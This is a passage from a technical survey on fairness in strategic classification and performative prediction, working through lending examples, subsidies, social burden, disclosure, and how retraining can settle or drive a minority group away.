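In the example, $\sigma_A$ is 0.9 and $\sigma_B$ is 0.75. Hu and colleagues prove that $\sigma_B$ never exceeds $\sigma_A$, and that a lender that minimizes errors chooses a threshold between the two, however it weighs wrongful acceptances against wrongful rejections. At any threshold in that range, all wrongful acceptances are in group A and all wrongful rejections are in group B. The same holds for several features with linear costs, where applicants change whichever feature raises their score most per unit of cost.

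In the example, raising the threshold by 0.01 within this range removes wrongful acceptances equal to 1% of group A and adds wrongful rejections equal to 1% of group B. A lender who counts both errors equally is therefore indifferent between 0.75 and 0.9, but most lenders would not be. The hypothetical lender in Hardt, Price and Srebro's credit study broke even on borrowers with an 82% chance of avoiding default, so each default cost it about 4.6 times what a good loan earned. A lender with the same ratio of losses to earnings would choose 0.9, and its only errors would be rejecting qualified people in group B.

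A threshold of 0.9 for group A and 0.75 for group B would eliminate the errors. Hu and colleagues rule this out because a decision-maker can rarely apply different rules to legally protected groups.

### Subsidies that leave applicants worse off

If unequal costs cause the errors, a lender might pay part of group B's costs. Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy that is worthwhile for the lender can make some people in both groups worse off and no applicant better off. In their example, scores are again spread evenly, the cutoffs are 0.4 for group A and 0.3 for group B, and the cost functions are $c_A(x)=8\sqrt{x}+x$ and $c_B(x)=12\sqrt{x}$. The last two rows of the table follow from these functions and give costs as a fraction of the value of acceptance.

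| | No subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group B's costs the lender pays | 0 | 44% |
| Published threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Lowest true score accepted in group A | 0.272 | 0.400 |
| Lowest true score accepted in group B | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| Cost to a group B applicant with a true score of 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Cost to a group B applicant with a true score of 0.45 | 0 | 0.46 |

Without the subsidy, the lender tolerates some unqualified people from group A because a stricter threshold would exclude too many qualified people from group B. The subsidy brings group B's reach closer to group A's, so the lender can raise the threshold. Its error rate falls from 6.4% to 2.4% of applicants. But the higher threshold costs group B's applicants more than the subsidy saves them, and group A's applicants face the same threshold with no subsidy.

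Hu and colleagues find the same effect with linear costs, and even with a lender who penalizes wrongful rejections twice as heavily as wrongful acceptances. They suggest that a lender can avoid the harm by keeping its classifications the same when it introduces a subsidy. In this example, though, the lender would have no incentive to do so. It already classifies group B perfectly at the old threshold, so adding a subsidy while keeping that threshold would cost money and let in unqualified people.

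### The cost of being recognized as qualified

Error rates do not show what accepted people had to spend. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with the social burden, the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted:

$$\mathcal B_+(f) = \mathbb E\Big[\min_{x' :\, f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; Y=1\Big].$$

They assume that it costs more to look like a better risk and nothing to look like a worse one. Any classifier is then equivalent to a threshold on a person's apparent probability of a good outcome. As the threshold rises, accuracy after manipulation increases up to some point at or above 0.5 and then declines, while the social burden never falls. An institution that becomes more accurate by guarding against manipulation therefore always adds to the burden on qualified people.

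In the example with budgets of 0.2 and 0.05, suppose costs are proportional to the increase in score. The burdens are then as follows.

| Published threshold | Applicants misclassified | Burden in group A | Burden in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7.5% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 7.5% | 0.33 | 1.33 |

Moving from 0.75 to 0.9 multiplies both burdens by sixteen without improving accuracy. At 0.9, the average qualified person in group B would have to spend more than the loan is worth.

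The social burden includes costs that people decline to pay. If it included only actual spending, the figures at 0.9 would be 0.33 for group A and 0.08 for group B. Group B would appear less burdened because half of its qualified members had given up.

Milli and colleagues also prove that the burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, and that the difference grows as the institution becomes more accurate.

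### Anticipating manipulation

The lender who moved its threshold to 0.9 was anticipating manipulation. In *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (2022), Zhang, Khalili and colleagues study how anticipating manipulation affects fairness when the lender can set a separate threshold for each group. They model a different kind of manipulation, such as paying someone else to take an exam. An unqualified person who cheats gets a score drawn at random from the distribution of qualified people's scores. Each person knows their own cost of cheating, but the lender knows only the distribution of costs in each group.

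People cheat if the cost is less than the increase in their chance of acceptance. Suppose unqualified people's scores have density $2(1-x)$ and qualified people's have density $2x$. At a threshold of 0.5, cheating raises an unqualified person's chance of acceptance from 25% to 75%. At 0.9 it raises it from 1% to 19%, and at 0.1 from 81% to 99%. Cheating helps least when the lender accepts almost no one or almost everyone, so a lender who anticipates cheating moves each group's threshold away from the middle, either up or down.

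A lender that anticipates applicants' responses lowers a group's threshold if lending to the whole group would be profitable, and raises it if not. If lending to everyone would be profitable in one group but not the other, the first group's threshold falls and the second's rises. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap between the groups then widens, whether measured by demographic parity or equal opportunity, provided the score distributions meet a further condition. The condition holds whenever the two groups' score distributions match among qualified members and also among unqualified members. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the model to US credit scores and found that anticipation widened the gap between black applicants and other groups.

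When neither group as a whole would be profitable to lend to, a lender that anticipates cheating can instead narrow the gap between the groups or reverse it. If cheating is easy enough in the advantaged group, the lender raises that group's threshold so far that the group loses its advantage.

Zhang and colleagues measure these gaps on people's features before manipulation, so their theorems compare how strict the thresholds are for honest applicants and do not count cheaters whom the lender accepts.

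Adding a fairness constraint changes the incentive to cheat. Depending on the groups' sizes and qualifications, the constraint can increase cheating in one group and reduce it in the other, or reduce it in both. A lender unaware of manipulation can earn more from both groups with a constraint than without one, because the constraint happens to move the thresholds closer to those a lender aware of manipulation would set.

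### Constraining the burden gap

A lender can also build the burden into training. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, start by showing that equal acceptance rates do not guarantee equal burdens. Suppose the lender rejects the same share $P$ of both groups, a rejected member of group $g$ falls short of the threshold by $s_g$ on average, and each point costs $k_g$. The difference in burden is then

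$$G = P\,(k_B s_B - k_A s_A).$$

The average here covers everyone in the group, though Keswani and Celis can also restrict it to qualified people. Parity fixes only $P$. Even if raising a score by a given amount is equally hard for both groups, group B has the larger burden if its rejected members are further below the threshold.

One study tested every pair of thresholds, one for black applicants and one for white applicants, on a 100-point scale of US credit scores, assuming that raising a score costs one unit per point. Among pairs with almost equal acceptance rates, the burden gap ranged from 12 points in black applicants' favor to 30 points against them. The most accurate pair was 86% accurate with a constraint on the burden gap and 88% accurate without it.

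The loss of parity can be larger. In a second test, a classifier predicted which Californians earned more than $50,000. Keswani and Celis assumed that changing one's type of employer takes 100 units of effort, changing occupation 10 and working an extra hour a week 1, and that each change takes black people twice as much effort as white people. Training for accuracy alone gave a burden gap of 2.23 and a selection rate 11 points lower for black people than for white people. A parity constraint brought the selection rates to within about a point of each other but only halved the burden gap, to 1.12. The burden constraint cut the gap to 0.04, but the selection rate was then 24 points higher for black people. Accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%.

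The size of that trade-off partly reflects the assumption that one group needs twice the resources to respond. The constraint limits only the difference between the groups' burdens, so a lender could meet it by making acceptance harder for group A. And as Keswani and Celis acknowledge, making it easier to respond can also make it easier to game the classifier.

### Protecting the group with the most errors

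*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* considers errors instead of costs. The lender seeks the classifier that minimizes the highest group error rate after everyone has responded. In the example with budgets of 0.2 and 0.05, this classifier has a threshold of 0.825 and misclassifies 7.5% of each group.

This approach gives a guarantee of the same form as in the static case. If the lender knows how people respond, it can treat the response as part of the classifier and work out which honest features lead to acceptance after people react. Those honest features come from one fixed distribution, so the usual sampling bounds apply to the combined rule. The number of examples needed depends on the complexity of the combined rules. For linear classifiers with distance-based costs, that complexity is one more than the number of features, the same as without manipulation.

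The simplest algorithm assumes separable costs, where the cost is the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones. The groups might differ, for instance, only in the price per unit. One threshold per group on these values is then enough to describe the best classifier, and the algorithm tries every combination that the training data distinguish. With high probability, the classifier's worst group error is within $\gamma$ of the best possible if the smallest group has on the order of

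$$\frac{G\log n + \log(G/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

examples, where $G$ is the number of groups, $n$ the total number of examples and $\delta$ the chance of failure. But there are $(n+1)^G$ combinations to try. With 1,000 examples, that is about a million for two groups and about $10^{15}$ for five.

For more general costs, a second method uses a random mixture of classifiers and the same kind of game as Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach. The lender must draw one classifier from the mixture and publish it before anyone responds. The mixture's average error is then the average of its classifiers' errors, which makes the problem tractable. If people had to respond before the draw, each response would depend on the whole mixture, and the errors could no longer be averaged this way.

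Two groups can have the same error rate but very different kinds of error. At 0.825, every error in group A is a loan to an unqualified person, while every error in group B is a refusal of a qualified one. The lender accepts all qualified members of group A but only three quarters of those in group B. Acceptance rates are 37.5% in group A and 22.5% in group B, so the 15-point gap remains. The minimax guarantee holds, but equal opportunity and demographic parity do not.

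### How much to disclose

All these methods assume that applicants know the rule. A lender could also try to narrow the gap by controlling what applicants learn. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) studies a lender who computes a linear score and tells applicants its weights with random noise added, where more noise means less transparency.

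With one feature, suppose the true weight is $\theta$, an applicant believes it is $\hat\theta$, and changing the feature by $d$ costs $a_g d^2/2$ in group $g$. The applicant changes it by $\hat\theta/a_g$. Rearranging Avasarala and colleagues' formulas gives the difference between the groups' average net gains:

$$\frac12\left(\frac1{a_A}-\frac1{a_B}\right)\Big(\theta^2-\mathbb E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big]\Big).$$

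Group A has lower costs, so the first bracket is positive. The gap is therefore largest when everyone knows the rule, and it shrinks as beliefs become less accurate. The same holds for several features, though some errors count more than others.

Avasarala and colleagues consider two kinds of applicants. Naive applicants treat the noisy weights as the true ones, so their errors grow without limit as noise increases. The gap falls to zero and then reverses, because group A can put more effort into the wrong changes. Bayesian applicants combine the noisy weights with what they already believed, and the gap for them is sometimes smallest at an intermediate level of transparency.

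That result depends on applicants' prior beliefs. With one feature, it requires applicants to be more uncertain than their actual error warrants, with a prior standard deviation more than $\sqrt2$ times the error in their initial guess. Suppose the true weight is 1, and applicants guess 1 but with a standard deviation of 1. They act on the correct weight whether the lender tells them nothing or everything. A noisy signal with a standard deviation of 1 pulls them away from it, and the gap shrinks by a quarter. For more confident applicants, the gap instead falls steadily as the lender reveals less.

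Opacity narrows the gap here by making people's efforts less effective, so both groups lose. In one of Avasarala and colleagues' examples with naive applicants, full disclosure gives average net gains of 0.375 in group A and 0.167 in group B. At the noise level that equalizes the groups' gains, each group gains 0.034, about 80% less than group B gains under full disclosure. This is a weak case for secrecy unless closing the gap is the only goal.

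The argument for disclosure is strongest when knowledge is unequal. People may learn about a rule from others like them, and so know only about the features common in their group. Someone with a salaried job may know how lenders treat tax returns, while a gig worker may know more about how they treat irregular income. In this model, full disclosure removes the gap if the groups have equal costs and differ only in what they know.

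A lender might disclose only part of the rule's purpose. Lv and colleagues argue that publishing a fairness constraint makes reversal more likely, while hiding it makes people waste effort and leads the lender to accept fewer qualified people. They propose publishing a list of possible constraints, such as demographic parity, equalized odds and no constraint, without saying which one applies. Applicants start with a belief about how likely each one is and update it after every decision. In the experiments, this led to smaller gaps and more acceptances of qualified people than either full publication or secrecy.

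This argument has two difficulties. First, an applicant's best response depends on the threshold, not on the reason for it, so reversal can occur even when people know the rule but don't know about the constraint. Hiding the constraint helps only if it also keeps the threshold uncertain. Second, Lv and colleagues prove that applicants' beliefs converge to the true constraint. If public knowledge of the constraint causes reversal, partial disclosure only postpones it.

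Their theorem that secrecy reduces acceptances of qualified people also holds only if some qualified people have to change their features to be accepted. At a threshold of 0.7 in the example, the lender accepts every qualified applicant, regardless of what the applicants know.

### Rewarding real improvement

The repairs described so far treat the higher scores people get by responding to a classifier as distortions. A lender could instead use only features that affect whether people repay, so that people who raise their scores also become more likely to repay. Credit scores do not always work this way. Keswani and Celis describe two people with the same income, debt and credit limit who each receive a $1,200 government payment. One puts it all towards credit card debt, and the other pays off $600 and saves $600. The first gets a higher credit score, though the two are arguably equally likely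 to repay a loan.

Suppose that in the example with budgets of 0.2 and 0.05, every increase in score is real. At a threshold of 0.7, the lender still accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B, but everyone it accepts is now qualified. It makes no errors, so equal opportunity and equalized odds both hold. Subsidies also become safer, because the lender has no unqualified applicants to keep out and so no reason to raise the threshold when it helps group B. Each person it helps becomes a good customer.

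Demographic parity still fails by 15 points. The groups started out identical, but one is now genuinely better qualified because its members had the means to improve. Correct decisions do not fix this unequal access to improvement. Hu and colleagues warn that it may be more troubling than gaming, because the classifier can deepen an inequality that the features then appear to justify.

The lender also has to know which features cause repayment, which Miller, Milli and Hardt identified as a hard problem. Leaving out a feature that predicts repayment but doesn't cause it can also make decisions less accurate.

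### When the assumed costs are wrong

The minimax method requires the full cost function of every group. Zhang and colleagues' lender needs the distribution of costs within each group. Keswani and Celis need only upper and lower limits on how quickly costs rise with the size of the change in features. Wider limits are more likely to contain the real costs but give a looser bound on the burden gap. If the real costs fall outside the limits, the bound no longer holds. Choosing the noise level that equalizes the groups' gains requires knowing their costs and, for Bayesian applicants, their prior beliefs. A rule based on causal features can be accurate without knowledge of costs, but its acceptance rates still depend on costs.

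Errors in the assumed costs lead to errors in the decisions. Suppose the lender in the minimax example thinks that people in group B can raise their scores by 0.1, when they can manage only 0.05. It sets the threshold at 0.85 and expects to misclassify 5% of each group. It is right about group A, but it wrongly rejects 10% of group B, or a third of the group's qualified members. If it had assumed that group B could not raise its scores at all, it would have set the threshold at 0.8. It would then have wrongly accepted 10% of group A and misclassified 5% of group B. Overestimating how far a disadvantaged group can raise its scores therefore harms the group that the method is meant to protect.

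None of these studies tested its method against measured costs. Zhang and colleagues had no real cost data, so they chose costs from standard probability distributions. Keswani and Celis assumed the doubled costs in their income test, and the minimax experiments also used assumed budgets for the groups.

Keswani and Celis suggest estimating costs from rejected applicants' past behavior. These estimates may be out of date by the time the lender uses them, for instance if a new AI tool has lowered the cost of improving an application for those who have it. They also leave out people who never responded. At a threshold of 0.9, half of the qualified people in group B do nothing, and the lender can infer only that reaching the threshold would have cost them more than the loan was worth.

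## Fairness when a model is retrained on the population it has changed

A lender that cannot predict how applicants will respond to a rule can publish it, then train a new rule on the applications that arrive. Many companies retrain their models regularly as their data change. But each new model changes the population again. Retraining may never settle on a final model, and if it does, that model may still treat groups unequally.

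### Stable and optimal models

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, the average loss on the population $\mathcal D(\theta)$ that the model produces:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the population that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

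In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a stable model is much easier to recognize than an optimal one. The lender retrains once on the current population and checks whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the lender would have to know how every other model would perform on the population that model would create.

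Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, an example that also works for lending. Suppose two types of applicant, $X=1$ and $X=-1$, are equally common. The lender predicts that an applicant will repay with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$. Applicants with higher predicted probabilities get better terms, which help them repay, so the true probability of repayment is $\tfrac12+0.2X+0.2\,\theta X$.

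If the lender starts by predicting 50% for everyone ($\theta=0$), it observes repayment rates of 70% and 30% and retrains to $\theta=0.2$. The rates then become 74% and 26%, so the next model has $\theta=0.24$. The one after that has $\theta=0.248$, and the sequence approaches 0.25. At that point the lender predicts 75% and 25% and observes those same rates, so the stable model is calibrated.

The optimal model has $\theta=1/3$. It predicts a repayment rate of 83% for the better type and 17% for the worse type, but the actual rates are 77% and 23%. By exaggerating the difference between the types, the lender makes their behavior more extreme and therefore easier to predict. This lowers the mean squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. If the two types were social groups, the optimal model would be miscalibrated for both and would widen the gap between them.

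### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues study the simplest form of retraining, in which each model is the best one for the population that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Whether this sequence settles depends on three quantities.

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the population responds. If two models are a distance $d$ apart, one can turn the population of the first into that of the second by moving people's data by at most $\varepsilon d$ on average.
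- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how abruptly the loss changes. The slope of the loss, as a function of the model's parameters, changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is a minimum curvature. The loss curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma$, so it has a single lowest point.

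The theorem is that if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Two models a distance $d$ apart produce populations that differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of the average loss on those populations differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss has a curvature of at least $\gamma$, this difference in slope can move its lowest point by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is one half, ten rounds bring the lender's model at least a thousand times closer to the stable one.

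Strong convexity also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the data, the two are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart.

The theorem can fail if any of its conditions is dropped. Suppose $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, the loss is $\theta Y$, and everyone's outcome is $Y=\varepsilon\theta_t$ after the lender deploys $\theta_t$, where $\varepsilon>0$ measures how strongly people respond. This loss has no curvature in $\theta$. Retraining picks $-1$ if $\theta_t$ is positive and $1$ if it is negative, so it alternates between the two forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The theorem also doesn't cover a lender that picks a cutoff by counting wrong decisions, because an error count is neither smooth nor convex. It does cover squared error, and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

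In their credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues used such a logistic regression on records of 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. Only one of the sensitivities they tried, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. Later work has extended conditions of this kind to other settings. For example, *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers training a shared model across many devices.

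### Stronger responses

When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 1 or more, retraining can fail to find a stable model. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1 by a small multiple of the accuracy sought. An efficient algorithm that works in general is therefore unlikely to exist.

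Their reduction is short. Let the loss be $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2-\theta\cdot z$, for which $\beta=\gamma=1$, and let everyone's data be $z=g(\theta)$ once the lender deploys $\theta$. For a fixed $z$, the best model is $z$ itself, so a stable model is a solution of $\theta=g(\theta)$. Now take any function $F$ that maps models to models and set

$$g(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\theta+\lambda F(\theta)$$

for a small $\lambda$. The stable models are then exactly the fixed points of $F$, which are hard to find in general. If $F$ stretches distances by at most a factor $K$, the sensitivity is at most $1+\lambda K$, which is barely above 1. The problem stays hard even when the loss is quadratic and the population responds linearly.

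Anagnostides and colleagues also show that an algorithm that learns about the population only by retraining on it may need exponentially many rounds. A lender could avoid these difficulties by penalizing large parameters enough that $\gamma$ exceeds $\varepsilon\beta$, but a penalty that strong changes the problem and can eliminate the stable models worth finding.

Optimal models are no easier to find. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues showed that finding the best rule in strategic classification is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues later proved that finding even a local optimum, a rule that no change to a single label would improve, is PLS-hard. PLS is a class of local search problems that probably have no efficient solution. Both results concern the worst case, so a particular population of borrowers may still be easy to handle.

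### Stability without fairness

Stability requires only that no other model has a lower average loss on the current population, and larger groups count for more in that average. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of what can result.

In the first, an online service predicts a single number for all its users, and its loss is the squared error. The correct number is 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B. Group A makes up 70% of users, so the best prediction is the average, 0.7. The loss is then 0.09 for group A and 0.49 for group B. Users tend to leave a service that serves them badly, so group A's share rises by a tenth of the difference in loss, to 74%. The service retrains and predicts 0.74, and the share rises to 78.8%. The amount by which group A's share exceeds 50% grows by a fifth each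 round, so no group B users remain after six rounds.

The last model predicts 1 for everyone and makes no errors on its remaining users, so it is stable. An auditor who sampled those users would find no disparity, because none of them are from group B.

In the second example, applicants raise their scores. True scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and people with a true score of at least 0.5 are qualified. When the lender publishes a threshold of $\theta$, members of group A raise their scores by $0.2\,\theta$ and members of group B by only $0.01\,\theta$. Group A is again 70% of the population.

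The lender starts with a threshold of 0.5. It wrongly accepts 10% of group A and 0.5% of group B, and then retrains to minimize errors. Since most applicants belong to group A, the new threshold is the one that classifies group A perfectly, 0.6. Group A responds to that as well, and the threshold rises to 0.62, then 0.624, and settles at 0.625. Accuracy is then 1 for group A but only 0.88 for group B, because the lender rejects almost a quarter of group B's qualified members. (This requires each response to start from the applicant's true score. The formula that Jin and colleagues print adds each increase to the last, in which case the threshold would never stop rising.)

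Retraining thus turns a rule that was too lenient toward group A into one that is too strict toward group B. The lender in Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's model calculated a similar threshold from known costs, whereas this lender reaches it by fitting the latest data, without knowing the costs. The groups' sizes determine which group the errors occur in. If group A made up 30% of the population, the threshold would settle at about 0.505, and every error would be a wrongful acceptance in group A.

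Neither example meets the conditions for guaranteed convergence. The first has several stable models, while the theorem allows only one, and the second measures loss by counting errors. But a model with the lowest average loss can be unfair even if nobody reacts to it. In the first example, group B's loss was more than five times group A's before anyone had left.

### Users who leave

In the first example, a service with equal numbers from each group would predict 0.5, both groups would have the same loss, and nothing would change. That model is fair and performatively stable. But if group A had 50.1% of the users, group B would be gone after 35 rounds. Performative stability does not prevent a small disturbance from growing and moving the model away from the stable point.

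Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study when such disturbances grow. In their model, group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users, a share $\nu$ of whom stay for the next round, and $b_k$ new users join:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(\mathcal R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k.$$

Here $\mathcal R_k$ is the group's average loss, and fewer people stay when it is higher.

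Suppose the right predictions for two groups are 1 and $-1$, the loss is squared error, and a group with loss $\mathcal R$ keeps a share $e^{-\mathcal R}$ of its users. When the groups are equal in size, the service predicts 0. Each group then has a loss of 1 and keeps 37% of its users, and newcomers replace the rest. If one group instead starts with 1% more users and the other with 1% fewer, the prediction moves to 0.01, which lowers the larger group's loss by about 0.02 and raises its retention by about 2%. After one round, its surplus has grown from 1% to 1.1%, and it keeps growing.

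Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general test of whether the balance between groups that start out equal is stable. The balance is unstable if the number measuring how strongly a group's loss depends on the mix of users is larger than the number measuring how weakly users react to losses, as in this example, where the numbers are 4 and 3.4. The only other equilibria serve one group perfectly. If the loss is the absolute error instead of the squared error, the service fits the majority's value exactly whenever there is a majority, and no pattern of retention makes the balance stable.

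They also simulated a classifier serving two groups of 1,000 users. It started with similarly high accuracy on both. By chance, one group then supplied slightly less data, so the next model fitted that group slightly worse, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from it. Their motivating case is a speech recognizer that works badly for people with minority accents. Any system retrained on data from the users who stay could have the same problem, including a language model trained on its users' feedback.

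Their remedy is distributionally robust optimization. Instead of the average loss on the observed population $P$, the service minimizes the highest average loss on any population $Q$ within a distance $r$ of it:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le r}\;\mathbb E_{Z\sim Q}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

This gives more weight to examples with high losses, so the service doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. If the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of users, a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ is enough to make the worst-case loss an upper bound on every group's loss. If that group has 20% of users, the radius is 16. The bound is tight only when losses vary much more between groups than within them.

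Keeping the loss low for every group also keeps members from leaving. In a text autocompletion task with paid online workers, the method increased minority users' satisfaction and slowed the growth in disparity.

### Fairness methods inside the loop

A lender could also apply an ordinary fairness method every time it retrains its model. Jin and colleagues argue that two standard methods can prevent repeated retraining from settling.

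The first adds a penalty on the variance of the groups' losses. Take two groups of equal size and a model that predicts $\theta x$. Everyone in the first group has $x=1$ and a true outcome of $-1$, and everyone in the second has $x=2$ and a true outcome of 1. With squared error, the groups' losses are $(1+\theta)^2$ and $(1-2\theta)^2$. They are equal at $\theta=0$, where both are 1, and at $\theta=2$, where both are 9, so the penalty is zero at both points. Between them, it peaks at $\theta=1$. With a weight of 0.6 on the penalty, the total has a second derivative of $-0.4$ at the peak, so it is no longer convex and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

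Losing the guarantee does not prove that retraining will fail. In this example the data never change, so retraining has no shift to adapt to. But Jin and colleagues also simulated users leaving in response to their losses, and the model did not settle when the variance penalty had a weight of 0.5.

Their second example uses distributionally robust optimization. The right predictions are again 1 for group A and $-1$ for group B. A group's share of the population grows when the prediction $\theta$ moves toward it, with group A's share equal to $(1+\theta)/2$. At first group A has 40% of the population and the higher loss. The method raises group A's weight to 60%, so the new prediction is $0.6-0.4=0.2$. Group A's share then becomes 60%, and group B has the higher loss. The method then gives group B 60% of the weight, the prediction becomes $-0.2$, and the cycle repeats forever.

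The example shows that corrections based on old losses can overshoot, but it is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. The cycle occurs because the calculation sets the weights from the previous model's losses and only then fits the new model. If the lender solved for both together, as the definition above requires, it would choose $\theta=0$ immediately and stay there. The example also lies outside the range in which ordinary retraining is sure to converge. With no fairness method, every prediction between $-1$ and 1 is stable.

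### A penalty that keeps the loss convex

Jin and colleagues propose penalizing the squares of the groups' losses instead of the differences between them. With $p_s$ for group $s$'s share of the population and $\mathcal L_s$ for its average loss, the lender minimizes

$$\sum_s p_s\,\mathcal L_s(\theta)+\rho\sum_s p_s\,\mathcal L_s(\theta)^2,$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square of a convex loss that is never negative is also convex, so the total keeps its minimum curvature $\gamma$. The penalty makes a reduction in a group's loss count $1+2\rho\mathcal L_s$ times as much as before, so the group with the higher loss gets more weight. Unlike the variance penalty, it never rewards the lender for making the better-off group worse off.

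The first of two variants squares each person's loss instead of each group's, so it requires no group labels. The second multiplies each group's weight by $1+\rho$ times its loss under the previous model. It also uses old losses, but responds to them in proportion. With $\rho=1$, it would move the prediction in the cycling example from 0.2 to 0.004 in one round.

Their convergence theorem allows the next population to depend on the last one as well as on the model. Suppose two lenders' models and populations differ by some total distance. After one round, the populations differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance, and the retrained models by at most $\tilde\beta/\gamma$ times as much again, where $\tilde\beta$ is the smoothness of the penalized loss. The total shrinks, and retraining converges to a single model, if

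$$\varepsilon\,(1+\tilde\beta/\gamma)<1.$$

If $\beta/\gamma=2$ and there is no penalty, the tolerated sensitivity is 1/3, compared with 1/2 in Perdomo and colleagues' setting, where the population has no memory. A penalty that doubles the smoothness constant $\beta$ lowers the tolerated sensitivity from 1/3 to 1/5. The stronger the lender makes the fairness penalty, the less strongly people can respond before the guarantee fails.

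Jin and colleagues calculate $\tilde\beta$ for the two squared penalties as $(1+2\rho\bar\ell)\beta$, where $\bar\ell$ is the largest possible loss. This formula leaves out part of the curvature that squaring adds. For squared error with losses of at most 1 and $\rho=1$, it implies that the version without group labels tolerates a sensitivity of 1/4, but the correct figure is 1/8.

They also prove that a larger $\rho$ never widens the gap in losses at the stable model. The proof covers two groups whose shares change while their members' data stay the same. It assumes that the majority always has the lower loss and that a larger gap in losses always leads to a larger gap in the groups' shares.

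Outside these conditions, the penalty may only delay the harm. In the example where group A starts with 70% of users, setting $\rho=1$ lowers the first prediction from 0.7 to about 0.63, and group A's share grows to 72.5% instead of 74%. But the prediction stays above 0.5 for any value of $\rho$, so group A always has the lower loss and group B still disappears.

Jin and colleagues tested their three methods in simulations:

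| Task | Simulated response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a mean for two groups, initially 30% and 70% of users | Users leave a service that suits them badly | Smaller gaps in losses and shares with a larger $\rho$; reweighting worked best |
| Predicting creditworthiness for two age groups | People leave and also change some features | Smaller gaps; the penalty on individual losses worked best |
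| Recognizing handwritten digits, with 0–4 and 5–9 as the groups | Groups shrink when their loss is high | Smaller gaps, but two of the methods did not settle at the highest $\rho$ |

The digit recognizer was a neural network, whose loss does not meet the theorem's conditions. Each group had a guaranteed minimum share of 2% in the first simulation and 10% in the last, so no group could vanish as group B did. The credit and digit data were real, but the researchers chose the rules for how people left or changed their features.

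### Fair loans that lower credit scores

A model can harm a group in a single round, even if nobody games it or leaves. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) ask whether a fairness rule leaves the disadvantaged group with a higher average score after one round of lending. Kehrenberg and colleagues count this as another case of performative prediction, since the decisions change the population that the next model will be applied to.

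In a credit simulation by Liu and colleagues, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs that chance to be at least 80% to avoid an expected loss. Liu and colleagues prove that lending for maximum profit never lowers a group's average score as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does. However, the bank then turns down people with chances between two thirds and 80%, who would on average benefit from a loan. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend somewhat more to the group helps it by reaching these people, but a rule that makes the bank lend much more harms the group because the additional borrowers default too often.

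A calculation with simple distributions shows how this depends on the group's size. Suppose a person's chance of repayment is $x$, with density $2(1-x)$ in the disadvantaged group and $2x$ in the other group. If the bank lends to the top share $s$ of the disadvantaged group, the group's average score changes by

$$75\,s\,(1-2\sqrt{s}).$$

This is highest at $s=1/9$ and becomes negative above $s=1/4$. The table shows the bank's profit-maximizing choices with no fairness rule and under demographic parity.

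| Rule | Disadvantaged group's share of applicants | Share of the group that gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 4.0% | +1.8 |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 11.6% | +2.8 |
| Demographic parity | 25% | 21.3% | +1.2 |
| Demographic parity | 10% | 29.7% | −2.0 |

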